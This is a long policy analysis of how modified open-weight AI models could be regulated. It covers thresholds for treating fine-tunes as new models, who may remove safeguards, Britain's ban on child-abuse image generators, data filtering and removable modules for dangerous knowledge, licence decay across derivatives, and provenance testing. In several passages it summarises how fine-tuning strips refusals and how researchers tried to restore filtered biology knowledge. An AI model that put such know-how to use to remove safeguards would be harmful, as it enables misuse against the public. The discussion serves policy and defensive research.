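A regulator could look at what the modified model does instead of how much computing went into it. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to do this in a report for the Commission's research centre. Their preferred method scores the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and adds up the sizes of the differences. If the original scores 5, 4, 6 and 3, and the modified version scores 5, 4, 4 and 5, the distance between them is 4. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeded a threshold, which the researchers leave to policymakers.

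This method would detect a change that took little computing but made a model much more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research that lists fine-tuning a smaller model among the ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a computing threshold. But the method would probably not detect an accidental loss of refusals, because a model that stops refusing can be as capable as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, and they leave measuring tendencies to future work. They also considered comparing the two models' answers question by question, which detects narrower changes but depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

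Under a purpose-based test, duties depend on what the modified model is for. The AI Act already applies such a test to complete products. Hacker and Holweg explain that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its personnel department starts screening job applicants with a general chatbot, even if the company has changed no weights. Most of the duties for such uses will apply from December 2027. The test makes sense for the personnel department, which knows how it is using the chatbot, but works less well for someone who uploads a modified model for others to use as they like. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) similarly notes that the purpose of a general-purpose system can be hard to discern.

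Hacker and Holweg would judge modifications mainly by risk. They think a strict version, which would treat every fine-tune as significant until tests showed otherwise, would burden small firms too much. They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a short, structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found a major risk. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, unlike fine-tuning on hate speech.

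Hacker and Holweg's test is better than one based on computing alone, but its examples depend mostly on whether the data look dangerous. The data in the 2023 and 2026 experiments looked harmless, and a reviewer who only read them would have approved both datasets. Hacker and Holweg recognise that even small fine-tunes can have unexpected effects, and elsewhere they recommend that modifiers test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. The review should include this testing, because a company can't know whether its homework helper still refuses to explain how to make a bomb without asking it.

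### California's attempt to reach back to the developer

California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made the original developer responsible for most derivatives of its model. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become the developer of a new covered model only by using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Fine-tuning below either threshold would have produced a derivative. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both its model and the derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

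For a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, the EU threshold would be about 6.7×10^25, more than twice California's. The bigger difference is that, for modifications below the threshold, S.B. 1047 explicitly required the original developer to guard against what modifiers might do.

Supporters of open weights objected that a developer shouldn't answer for a stranger who trains a copy to do harm. Developers might respond by not publishing their models, which would also deprive the hospital and the ministry of theirs. These objections are serious, but the bill was milder than they imply. It required reasonable care, which is less than a guarantee, and developers had to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives they controlled. Cheap fine-tunes are also the easiest modifications to foresee. OpenAI tried malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss before release, and it is fair for a law to require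 the same of other developers of very capable models.

Newsom had a different objection, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the EU's threshold and to the law he signed a year later.

That law, S.B. 53, drops the idea of derivatives. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Their own later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 total. The law covers only developers who have used that much computing themselves, or plan to, so someone who spends $2,000 fine-tuning a published model has no duties under it. The original developer also has no duty under the law to prevent harm from that person's version.

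The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went slightly further. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that would bring it closer to California's law.

The newer laws are easier to obey because they give developers duties only for models they made themselves. The objection is that no one may have any duties for a cheap derivative. Putting the whole burden on modifiers wouldn't fully solve this, since many are anonymous or can't pay for the harm they cause.

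A modest duty would fill much of the gap. Developers would publish their safety tests along with the weights. Anyone who then published a modified model, or offered it to customers, would run the same tests on both versions and report both sets of scores. Generating 1,000-token answers to 330 test questions produces 330,000 tokens and costs a few dollars at most. Careful testing would cost more, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the tests because a single run can mislead. Even so, a company that can afford to build a product on a model can afford this, and people who modify a model only for their own use could be exempt. The tests would alert the hospital that weakened its model's safeguards without noticing, but the duty wouldn't stop someone who removed them on purpose and was willing to report the result.

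## Who may remove a model's safeguards

Anyone who has the weights of a current open model can remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes this as quick and cheap. The rules for modification don't settle who should be allowed to do it, because they are mostly based on the size of a change or the purpose of the changed model. Removing safeguards can be a tiny change that serves almost any purpose, so it needs a separate permission.

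That permission should be required only for deliberate removal, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and a hospital that does this needs a warning more than a penalty. A rule would also have to list the safeguards it protects. Refusals are the best known, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that people can also remove the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made, which makes fakes harder to trace.

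### Why people do it

Safety researchers remove safeguards to find out how they fail. Thinking Machines says researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. Developers also remove safeguards. OpenAI needed a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused for its worst-case test.

Security teams need models that will discuss attacks, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found. Other people run into excessive caution. A nurse may ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal, but someone in danger could ask the same question, so a model trained to be careful will sometimes withhold the answer from the nurse.

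The best-documented harm involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports this material, found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

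Published counts of altered models are rough. Casper and colleagues say that people have fine-tuned "thousands" of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. That shows the practice is common, so a ban would affect many people, but the count is weak evidence of harm because a novelist and a fraudster may download the same file. The Internet Watch Foundation found a single webpage linking to image models made to depict 128 named victims of abuse. Those models are a much stronger reason for legal action because they have no innocent use.

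### Four possible rules

A government could allow people to remove a model's safeguards and punish only harmful use. It could let them remove safeguards in private but forbid them to distribute the modified model. It could also restrict removal to approved researchers or forbid it entirely.

| Rule | What the authorities could detect | Who would be likely to obey | Research lost |
|---|---|---|---|
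| Punish harmful use only | The harm, if a victim reports it | People who fear that police will trace them | None |
| Forbid distribution | Public uploads and sales | Large hosts, companies and people with named accounts | Sharing altered models so that others can check a result |
| Approved researchers only | Uploads, sales and published research | Universities and companies | Work by students, small firms and independent researchers |
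| Forbid removal outright | The same | The same, including safety researchers | Most work on how safeguards fail, and worst-case tests before release |

Private removal leaves no trace outside the computer where it happens, so an outright ban would mainly affect people who publish what they do, many of them researchers. A ban would let prosecutors charge a fraudster with possessing an altered model when they couldn't prove what the fraudster did with it. But that benefit seems smaller than the harm of losing the tests that show how dangerous a model is.

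An approval process would let some of that research continue, but it would bring back the problems of vetting researchers. It would also be odd to make a student apply for permission to alter a model when thousands of altered models can already be downloaded.

A ban on distribution is more promising, because most unskilled people can only get an altered model by downloading it. Hosts can see uploads, and sellers have to advertise. Copies would move to foreign or anonymous sites, but fewer casual users would find them. The drawback is that only people with the skill and hardware to alter a model themselves could have one that doesn't refuse, and the nurse probably has neither.

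For most open-weight models, punishing harmful use is probably enough. A model that writes gruesome murder scenes isn't much of a threat. A ban on distribution is easier to justify when a model gives serious help with weapons or hacking once its refusals are removed. Worst-case testing can identify such models. Even under such a ban, researchers should be able to share copies with each other. An outright ban makes sense only when the altered model has hardly any lawful use.

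### Britain's ban on one kind of altered model

Britain is extending its ban on child sexual abuse images to the AI models made to produce them. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing, including a program, file or service, made or adapted to create such images or help create them. The definition covers downloadable weights as well as a website that runs them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

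The offence depends on what someone made the model for, whether or not they removed a safeguard. It covers a person who trains an image model to produce abuse images, even if the model never had any safeguards, and it doesn't affect a novelist who stops a text model from refusing. One harder case is someone who strips the filters from an image model to draw nude adults, if other people then use it to produce abuse images. The government says the offence targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse material and won't criminalise AI developers. But the definition doesn't include "specifically" or "solely", so the courts may have to decide how much the maker's purpose matters.

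People who possess or supply such a model have a defence if they can prove they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. People who make or adapt one can't use this defence. Hosts have separate protection if they didn't know what they were storing and remove it promptly once they find out. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, so they can't avoid it by using a foreign server.

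Under a law like this, a tester who gets a model to produce abuse images may commit a crime by making them. The Act contains defences for Ofcom (the communications regulator), the intelligence agencies and anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer might rely on the last defence, but it would have to prove its purpose in court after being charged.

Ministers can authorise testers in advance. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) explains that the testing clauses also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice wanted the defence to apply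 in Scotland and Northern Ireland too, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers decide when most of it takes effect. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still showed the image-generator offences for England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland as not in force. The Scottish offence will cover only photographs and images that look like photographs, while the other two will also cover material such as cartoons. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) notes that the Act also creates an offence aimed at AI tools for making intimate images.

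The ban suits this problem. Police who seize a computer will be able to bring charges over the model itself, even if its owner has deleted the images. Sellers will risk prosecution, and the ban will prevent little research if ministers authorise enough testers. It is harder to make the same case for banning text models that have merely stopped refusing requests, because most of them have plenty of lawful uses.

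### The comparison with copyright locks

American copyright law shows what a broader ban might look like. Section 1201 generally forbids people to bypass technical locks, even for harmless reasons, and separately forbids them to supply tools for doing so. A model's refusals probably aren't locks of this kind, because they don't control access to a copyrighted work, but a law against removing safeguards could have the same structure.

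Section 1201's ban applies regardless of purpose, so it needs exceptions, and it has a complicated set of them. Narrow permanent exceptions cover encryption research and security testing, and the Copyright Office considers temporary ones every three years. The temporary exemption for good-faith security research covers anyone who meets its conditions, so an independent researcher doesn't need a minister's approval. But if officials reject a proposed exemption, as they did for research into bias in AI, researchers have to wait for the next round. The temporary exemptions also don't cover supplying tools, so it may be illegal to give someone the means to break a lock even when they are allowed to break it.

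The banned tools still circulate, as copies of the DVD-unlocking program in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* did after the court's ruling. A ban on distributing altered models would probably have a similar result, in which respectable sites comply but determined people still find copies.

The British definition is better than the American one because it bans a narrow class of things without restricting ordinary research. The American exemption is better for independent researchers because its conditions are public and anyone can meet them. A list of approved testers is reasonable for child abuse images, since each successful test creates more of them. If a government bans the distribution of models altered to help with hacking, it should let anyone who meets published conditions share them for research.

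### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The British offence isn't aimed at the developers of the original models. But developers decide what a model learns, and someone who removes its refusals can't get knowledge from it that it never learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Some learned from ordinary web text, and others from the same text without documents that seemed related to dangerous biology. A program searched every document for terms on a list, and the strictest filter dropped any document with at least two of them. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to restore flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

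The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using about 300 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the biology in the filtered models, but it quickly defeated the safeguards added after training. People who modify a filtered model for ordinary purposes would therefore be less likely to bring back dangerous knowledge by accident.

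The resistance is modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily afford more, but they think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The project that produced their dataset spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests. Getting good data is an obstacle for an amateur, though not for a government, and it would become easier for everyone if somebody published a better dataset.

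O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of performance on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. But their models were weak by current standards, and a filter that drops one document in twelve could do damage that the tests missed.

Filtering training data doesn't help when someone supplies the missing information later. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions from biology papers when the researchers gave them the abstract containing each answer. An extra safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, prevented this, but no defence they tried worked when they combined the supplied text with further training. They suggest that a model adds little in such cases because a person with a search tool could find the information directly. This is fair for a single abstract, but less reassuring for a model that can read fifty papers and work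 out how they fit together.

Filtering also seems to work for specialised facts but not for general willingness to do harm. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to write a threatening letter, so filtering out scientific papers won't stop it. Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found one attempt at filtering ineffective, so how a developer filters may matter a great deal.

### Putting it in a removable part

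Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data keeps that knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for the researchers, but this would roughly double the training cost.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get a public and a restricted version of a model from one training run. The developer adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the training program always adjusts the virology module and only sometimes adjusts the rest of the network, so much of the virology knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users.

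The main experiment used a model of 800 million weights with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and a single training run gave 16 possible versions of the model, each with a different combination of modules. When half of the training documents had no subject label, modules worked better than filtering, because filtering lets unlabelled virology papers through. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, has called modular training promising.

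The results held for models with up to 5 billion weights, far fewer than Inkling's 975 billion. Roland and colleagues also allowed their attacker only about half a million tokens of training, about 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues allowed. Roland's team doesn't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with finished models instead. Many large models contain "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token. The researchers add new experts, move dangerous knowledge into them and delete them before release, then remove some of the dangerous knowledge that remains. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this reduced the score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, where guessing would give 25. A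 general knowledge score fell from 82.4 to 77.2, with most of the loss in biology and health.

After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology score had risen to only 42.8 per cent, while the score under the best rival method had gone back up to 78.3. This comparison is misleading for open weights because the researchers fine-tuned the model with the new experts attached, then removed those experts along with whatever biology they had absorbed. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The result shows that a developer can keep improving its own model before release without bringing back much dangerous knowledge, but not that an outsider would find the knowledge hard to restore.

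*Pristine Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators, where removing safeguards has done the best-documented harm. It gives the generator a detachable module for unsafe content. Training the generator with this separation from the start worked better than replacing parts of a finished model.

### What a duty could demand

A law can't reasonably require safeguards that nobody can remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so such a law would amount to a ban on open weights. Even a requirement to filter training data would be premature for most developers, since Thinking Machines still treats filtering as an open research question. A capable model might also infer the removed information by general reasoning.

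The evidence supports a narrower duty for developers who train very capable models from scratch and intend to publish them. Before training, they would have to decide which specialised knowledge about biological weapons to leave out or isolate, or explain why they had done neither. Before release, they would have to try to put that knowledge back into the exact version they planned to publish, both by further training and by supplying documents, and report how much effort this took. This duty would combine careful selection of training data with audits that have full access to the model, which the UK AI Security Institute considers two of the most important measures for open weights.

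Developers would also have to disclose more than they do now. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mention filtering their data without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. A regulator could see the full list of removed material in private, because publishing it would show attackers what to look for.

Hacking needs more research before a similar duty would make sense. Jin and colleagues reduced Qwen's score on cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.2 per cent, close to what guessing would achieve, but a model that fails a multiple-choice test may still be able to break into a computer. Their main tests of general ability also didn't include programming, the skill developers would most want to keep and attackers would most need.

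## Who may redistribute a model

A ban on distributing dangerous altered models would fall mainly on the people who upload models and the sites that store them. Both also distribute far more harmless copies than dangerous ones. Hugging Face held more than two million public models in October 2025. Without redistribution, people could use a model only if the developer published a version that suited their computer. But copies often lack the original's licence and warnings.

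### From Meta's page to a laptop

Meta published Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on Hugging Face in July 2024. Anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and accept Meta's licence. The page also had a list of prohibited uses, a model card with safety information and a record of changes to the files, which lets people say exactly which version they tested. Ideally, all of this would come with every redistributed copy of the model.

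Other people uploaded exact copies. Anyone can confirm that a copy is exact by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. But a copy's page may have no form to fill in, and it won't show a warning that Meta later adds to its own page.

People also compressed the model from 16 gigabytes to about 5 so that it would run on an ordinary laptop. Compression changes the hash, and Meta's test results no longer strictly apply, so the uploader should say which version they compressed and how. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, can store the licence and the name of the parent model inside the file. That is a sensible place for them because they stay with the file when someone moves it, although whoever makes the file can leave them out.

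In January 2025, DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers written by its R1 model and published the derivative as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Meta's licence requires the name of such a model to begin with "Llama", but this name doesn't. DeepSeek labelled the model with the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, although Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models also come under the terms of the models they started from. DeepSeek explained those terms in the model card, but a program that reads only the licence label would find "MIT".

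Ollama, a service for downloading models to run at home, then offered a compressed version as "deepseek-r1:8b". Someone who typed that name got a derivative of a Meta model, but the name didn't indicate that Meta's terms or warnings might apply. Nobody had hidden the model's origin, but after a few steps the name no longer showed it.

### What the licences require

Most licences for open-weight models are permissive, use-restricted or custom. A permissive licence lets people do almost anything if they keep the notices. A use-restricted licence also prohibits certain purposes and requires people to pass the prohibitions on. A company's custom licence may add conditions about its name or the size of the user's business.

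| Licence | Example | What someone passing on the model must do | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | Include the copyright notice and the licence text | None |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss-120b | Include the licence text, keep existing notices, mark changed files | None |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Include the licence and make its use restrictions binding on recipients | A list of harmful uses |
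| Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.1 8B | Include the licence and a notice, display "Built with Llama", start derivatives' names with "Llama" | Meta's list of prohibited uses; separate permission for the largest companies |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | Include the notice and licence text | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K2" |

Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61 per cent had permissive licences, about 18 per cent had custom licences that included a use policy, and 15 per cent had no stated licence. According to the personal site veda.ng, Google and Alibaba have replaced their own terms for Gemma and Qwen with Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek has replaced its own with MIT. This makes the models easier to build on, but it leaves the developers with hardly any control over how people use them.

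Alibaba has tried to keep some limits on the use of Qwen by publishing a separate usage policy. Chae and colleagues think the Apache licence overrides such policies, because it grants broad rights and does not allow additional limits on use. They are probably right, at least about a downloader who never saw the policy. A developer that wants enforceable restrictions has to put them in the licence.

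Size conditions can be narrower than they seem. Meta's 700-million-user limit counts a company's users in the month before the model's release, so it doesn't apply to a start-up that grows that large afterwards. Naming conditions are harder to police. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that in March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model built on Kimi K2.5 without crediting it. Whether that broke any terms depends on what Cursor and its suppliers had agreed privately. The same article reports that the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the MIT licence file before releasing a model built on DeepSeek V3, although keeping that notice was practically the licence's only condition.

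Under a clause in the CreativeML licence, users should make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. This is one of the few attempts to deal with outdated copies through a licence, but it only works if users know which model they have and know that a newer version exists.

Distillation is difficult for a licence to cover because the new model contains none of the old model's weights. Llama 3's licence banned using its output "to improve any other large language model". Llama 3.1's licence allows this but requires the new model's name to start with "Llama". In *Output derivatives clause*, Duan (2026) proposes a licence that would also apply to models trained on another model's output and require them to carry a notice of their origin. But Duan points out that many datasets on Hugging Face aren't labelled with the model that generated them, so someone could train on the output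 in good faith without seeing the licence.

Custom wording also makes honest companies hesitate. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar and unclear terms create legal risks that a real open-source licence doesn't. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models. A standard licence that restricts use would help too, because lawyers would need to read it only once.

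### Copyright or contract

A software licence normally works because copying a program without permission infringes copyright. The licence gives permission on conditions, and someone who ignores them may lose that permission. An American appeal court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a copyright owner can enforce open-source conditions through copyright.

Weights may have no copyright to license. American copyright protects works by human authors, and an algorithm sets the weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.0137. Chae and colleagues report that no court has settled the question and think copyright is unlikely. The accompanying software and documentation can be copyrighted, but someone who wants only the weights can leave them out.

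Whether a developer has copyright in a model's weights would decide whom it can sue. Suppose Anna accepts Meta's licence and uploads a copy of the model with no licence attached. Ben downloads her copy and puts it to a prohibited military use. If Meta has copyright in the weights, Ben needed its permission and Meta can sue him, even though he never dealt with the company. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, which Ben never agreed to. Meta could still sue Anna, but it would struggle to show how much money it lost, because it gives the model away.

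Meta's licence says that using or distributing the model counts as accepting it. American courts have been sceptical that people accept terms just by using a website, unless they had proper notice. A form with an "I accept" button gives the developer much better evidence of acceptance, but only against the person who clicked it.

The doubt also affects takedowns. After someone leaked the weights of the first LLaMA model in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to sites that were helping people get them. Such notices usually work because a host has little reason to defend a stranger's upload in court, but a host that did fight one might win.

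A developer should therefore write its licence to work as both a copyright licence and a contract, and get people to accept it explicitly. A government that wants to prohibit some use should pass a statute rather than rely on licences. A statute binds Ben whether or not he accepted the licence, and enforcing it doesn't depend on Meta being willing to sue.

### Other people's work inside the weights

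Weights can also contain somebody else's work, which the developer has no right to license. In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a participant in the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum illustrated this with a toy model whose 5 million weights do nothing but reproduce the source code of an early version of Linux. Linux's licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to keep it under the same licence. The toy model was labelled as MIT-licensed, but it would be strange if turning a program into weights were enough to escape the program's licence.

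Real models memorise much less of their training data. Two European courts reached different conclusions about them in November 2025. In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself and argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this, finding that training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights but that the weights didn't store the pictures (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

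A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. According to Taylor Wessing's translation (2025), the court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models, and that it didn't matter exactly how the memorisation worked. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court accepted copying to prepare training data under the EU's exception for text and data mining, but didn't extend the exception to training the model.

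Both courts could be right about the models they considered. The London judge found that the model before her didn't store the pictures, while the Munich court had seen a model reproduce the lyrics. If both are right, whether a file infringes copyright depends on what people can extract from it, and a host can't tell that from the label.

Neither ruling is final. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal because the legal question was new and reasonable lawyers might disagree. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. OpenAI's appeal is before Munich's higher court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In July 2026, the Munich court that had ruled against OpenAI also ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno. That decision was not yet final, according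 to *KI-Urteil* (2026).

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for Germany and the rest of the EU, but it may not do so soon. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The court doesn't have to follow this advice.

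These cases could hurt open-weight developers more than closed ones. The British judge accepted that downloading the weights in Britain counted as importing them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the web version of Stable Diffusion ran on servers abroad, so if Getty wins its appeal, the ruling would presumably apply only to the downloadable version. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI can move its servers or retrain its model, but the developer of a published model can't move copies on other people's computers, and a German host that stores a copy might be infringing too.

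Developers can at least be frank about what their licence covers. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) presents a Tamil language model and states that its Apache licence covers only the developer's own rights in the weights. A notice file lists training material that may come with restrictions, so users can judge the risk themselves. One of the tools that prepared the training data has a licence that treats a model trained substantially on the tool's output as a derivative.

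### How the terms disappear

*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly use restrictions fade. The researchers collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between parent models and their derivatives. They then picked out 1,916 models that had use restrictions and no recorded parent, and followed 133,812 of their descendants for up to ten generations. A program checked each model's licence for restrictions on harmful use. It was right 95 per cent of the time on 200 licences that the researchers also checked by hand.

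On a fitted curve, the share of descendants with a visible restriction halves every 1.31 generations, falling to 59 per cent after one generation, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three.

Xu and colleagues also counted the models whose public records were good enough to show which kind of terms applied. By the seventh generation, only 9 per cent had such records. They call this the "governance horizon", the depth at which at least 80 per cent of models can no longer be judged. Most of the loss happens earlier, when the first person modifies the model. After a single generation, only 38 per cent of models had adequate records.

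Restrictive licence terms persist better in software. When Xu and colleagues followed Python packages, these terms also weakened over the first two steps but then held roughly steady. The comparison is loose because they measured a different kind of restriction. They suggest, plausibly, that the terms persist because a software package lists the packages it needs in a form other programs can read. A fine-tuned model works without any record of its parent.

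Models labelled with permissive licences also often lack the licence text and copyright notice that those licences require. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause (another permissive licence). Only 171 (4.2 per cent) came with the full licence text, and only 132 of those also had a copyright notice. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed large organisations, seven had both. By contrast, 74 per cent of the applications that used the models had both for their own code.

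Jewitt and colleagues warn that missing text could leave users without a valid licence. That risk seems small when the developer chose the label, since a company that publicly says its model is under the MIT licence would have trouble suing people who relied on that statement. It is larger when someone unconnected to the developer added the label. The audit also found that only 121 of 2,104 applications repeated the notice of a properly documented model they used. Some of the others may not have needed to, because code that fetches a model from Hugging Face when it starts doesn't itself contain a copy.

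*Don't Trust the Label*, a July follow-up by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), traced licences from datasets to models to applications. Permissive terms survived the whole way 95 per cent of the time, but every kind of licence with stronger obligations survived less than 7 per cent. The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes code, restricts harmful uses, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and stated a licence didn't mention those terms. Only about 7 per cent of models on Hugging Face name their training data, so neither audit covers most of the site.

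Missing license information can put small projects at risk. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes speech models for Central Kurdish derived from a model whose weights may not be used commercially. Some of the audiobooks used in training also had a ban on derivatives. Neither restriction appears on the new models' pages. A Kurdish developer who fixes a bug and publishes the result could break terms they had no easy way to find.

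### What hosts can do

Hosts are in a good position to preserve this information, since most models pass through a few large sites.

| Measure | What Hugging Face does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | Lets uploaders require people to accept terms, give contact details or wait for approval | Someone can upload an ungated copy |
| File checks | Scans files for malware and unsafe code, and displays warnings | A scan can't tell whether a model gives dangerous advice |
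| Licence labels | Has a policy that asks for a licence, but doesn't enforce it | 65 per cent of models have no recognisable licence label |
| Records of descent | Shows a family tree based on what uploaders declare | Only about 30 per cent of models name a parent |
| Takedown | Removes models that break the law or its content rules | Downloaded copies keep working |

Takedown is the most drastic of these, but it often achieves little. In August 2024 Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. Other people re-uploaded it there, as its licence allowed, and it stayed easy to find. A host can block identical copies by banning the file's hash, but compressing the model or changing a single weight produces a new hash.

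It is still worth taking down image models made to depict abuse victims, because even a modest drop in downloads helps. A host that removes a model because of a security flaw should leave a page explaining why, because people who already have the file would otherwise find only a broken link.

Better records would help with many more models. Xu and colleagues simulated two host policies. Under the first, the host fills in a missing licence by copying it from an earlier model in the line. This did not change the seven-generation horizon when the host fixed fewer than half of the gaps, partly because some families have no usable licence to copy. Under the second, every model must have a declared position, and the host treats a model as restricted if no ancestor determines its position. Fixing half of the gaps this way extended the horizon to 8.5 generations on average, and fixing three quarters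 extended it to almost 20.

The second policy looks much better partly because the simulation counts a model as resolved once it has a label, even if the label is the host's cautious guess. A wrong guess would discourage people from using a model that its developer meant to be free.

It would be better for the host to require uploaders to say whether their model is based on another and, if so, which version. The host could fill in the parent's licence automatically, warn the uploader if the chosen label conflicts with it, and copy the parent's safety warnings to the new page. Uploaders could lie, but most missing records are probably the result of people not bothering to fill them in. A host that runs models for customers should also show the full name and version of the model it is running, which would have helped the people who thought they were running R1.

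### Tracing a model without its papers

Where records are missing, researchers can sometimes trace a model to its parent by comparing their weights. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, even if they give similar answers. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights closely match its parent's. Someone can disguise this similarity by reordering parts of the network in a way that leaves the answers unchanged, so a good test has to check for reordering too.

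A tester who can't see the weights can check whether one model was derived from another by comparing their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives models the same prompts and checks whether two of them agree more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivatives. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, so the test may perform differently on the biggest current ones.

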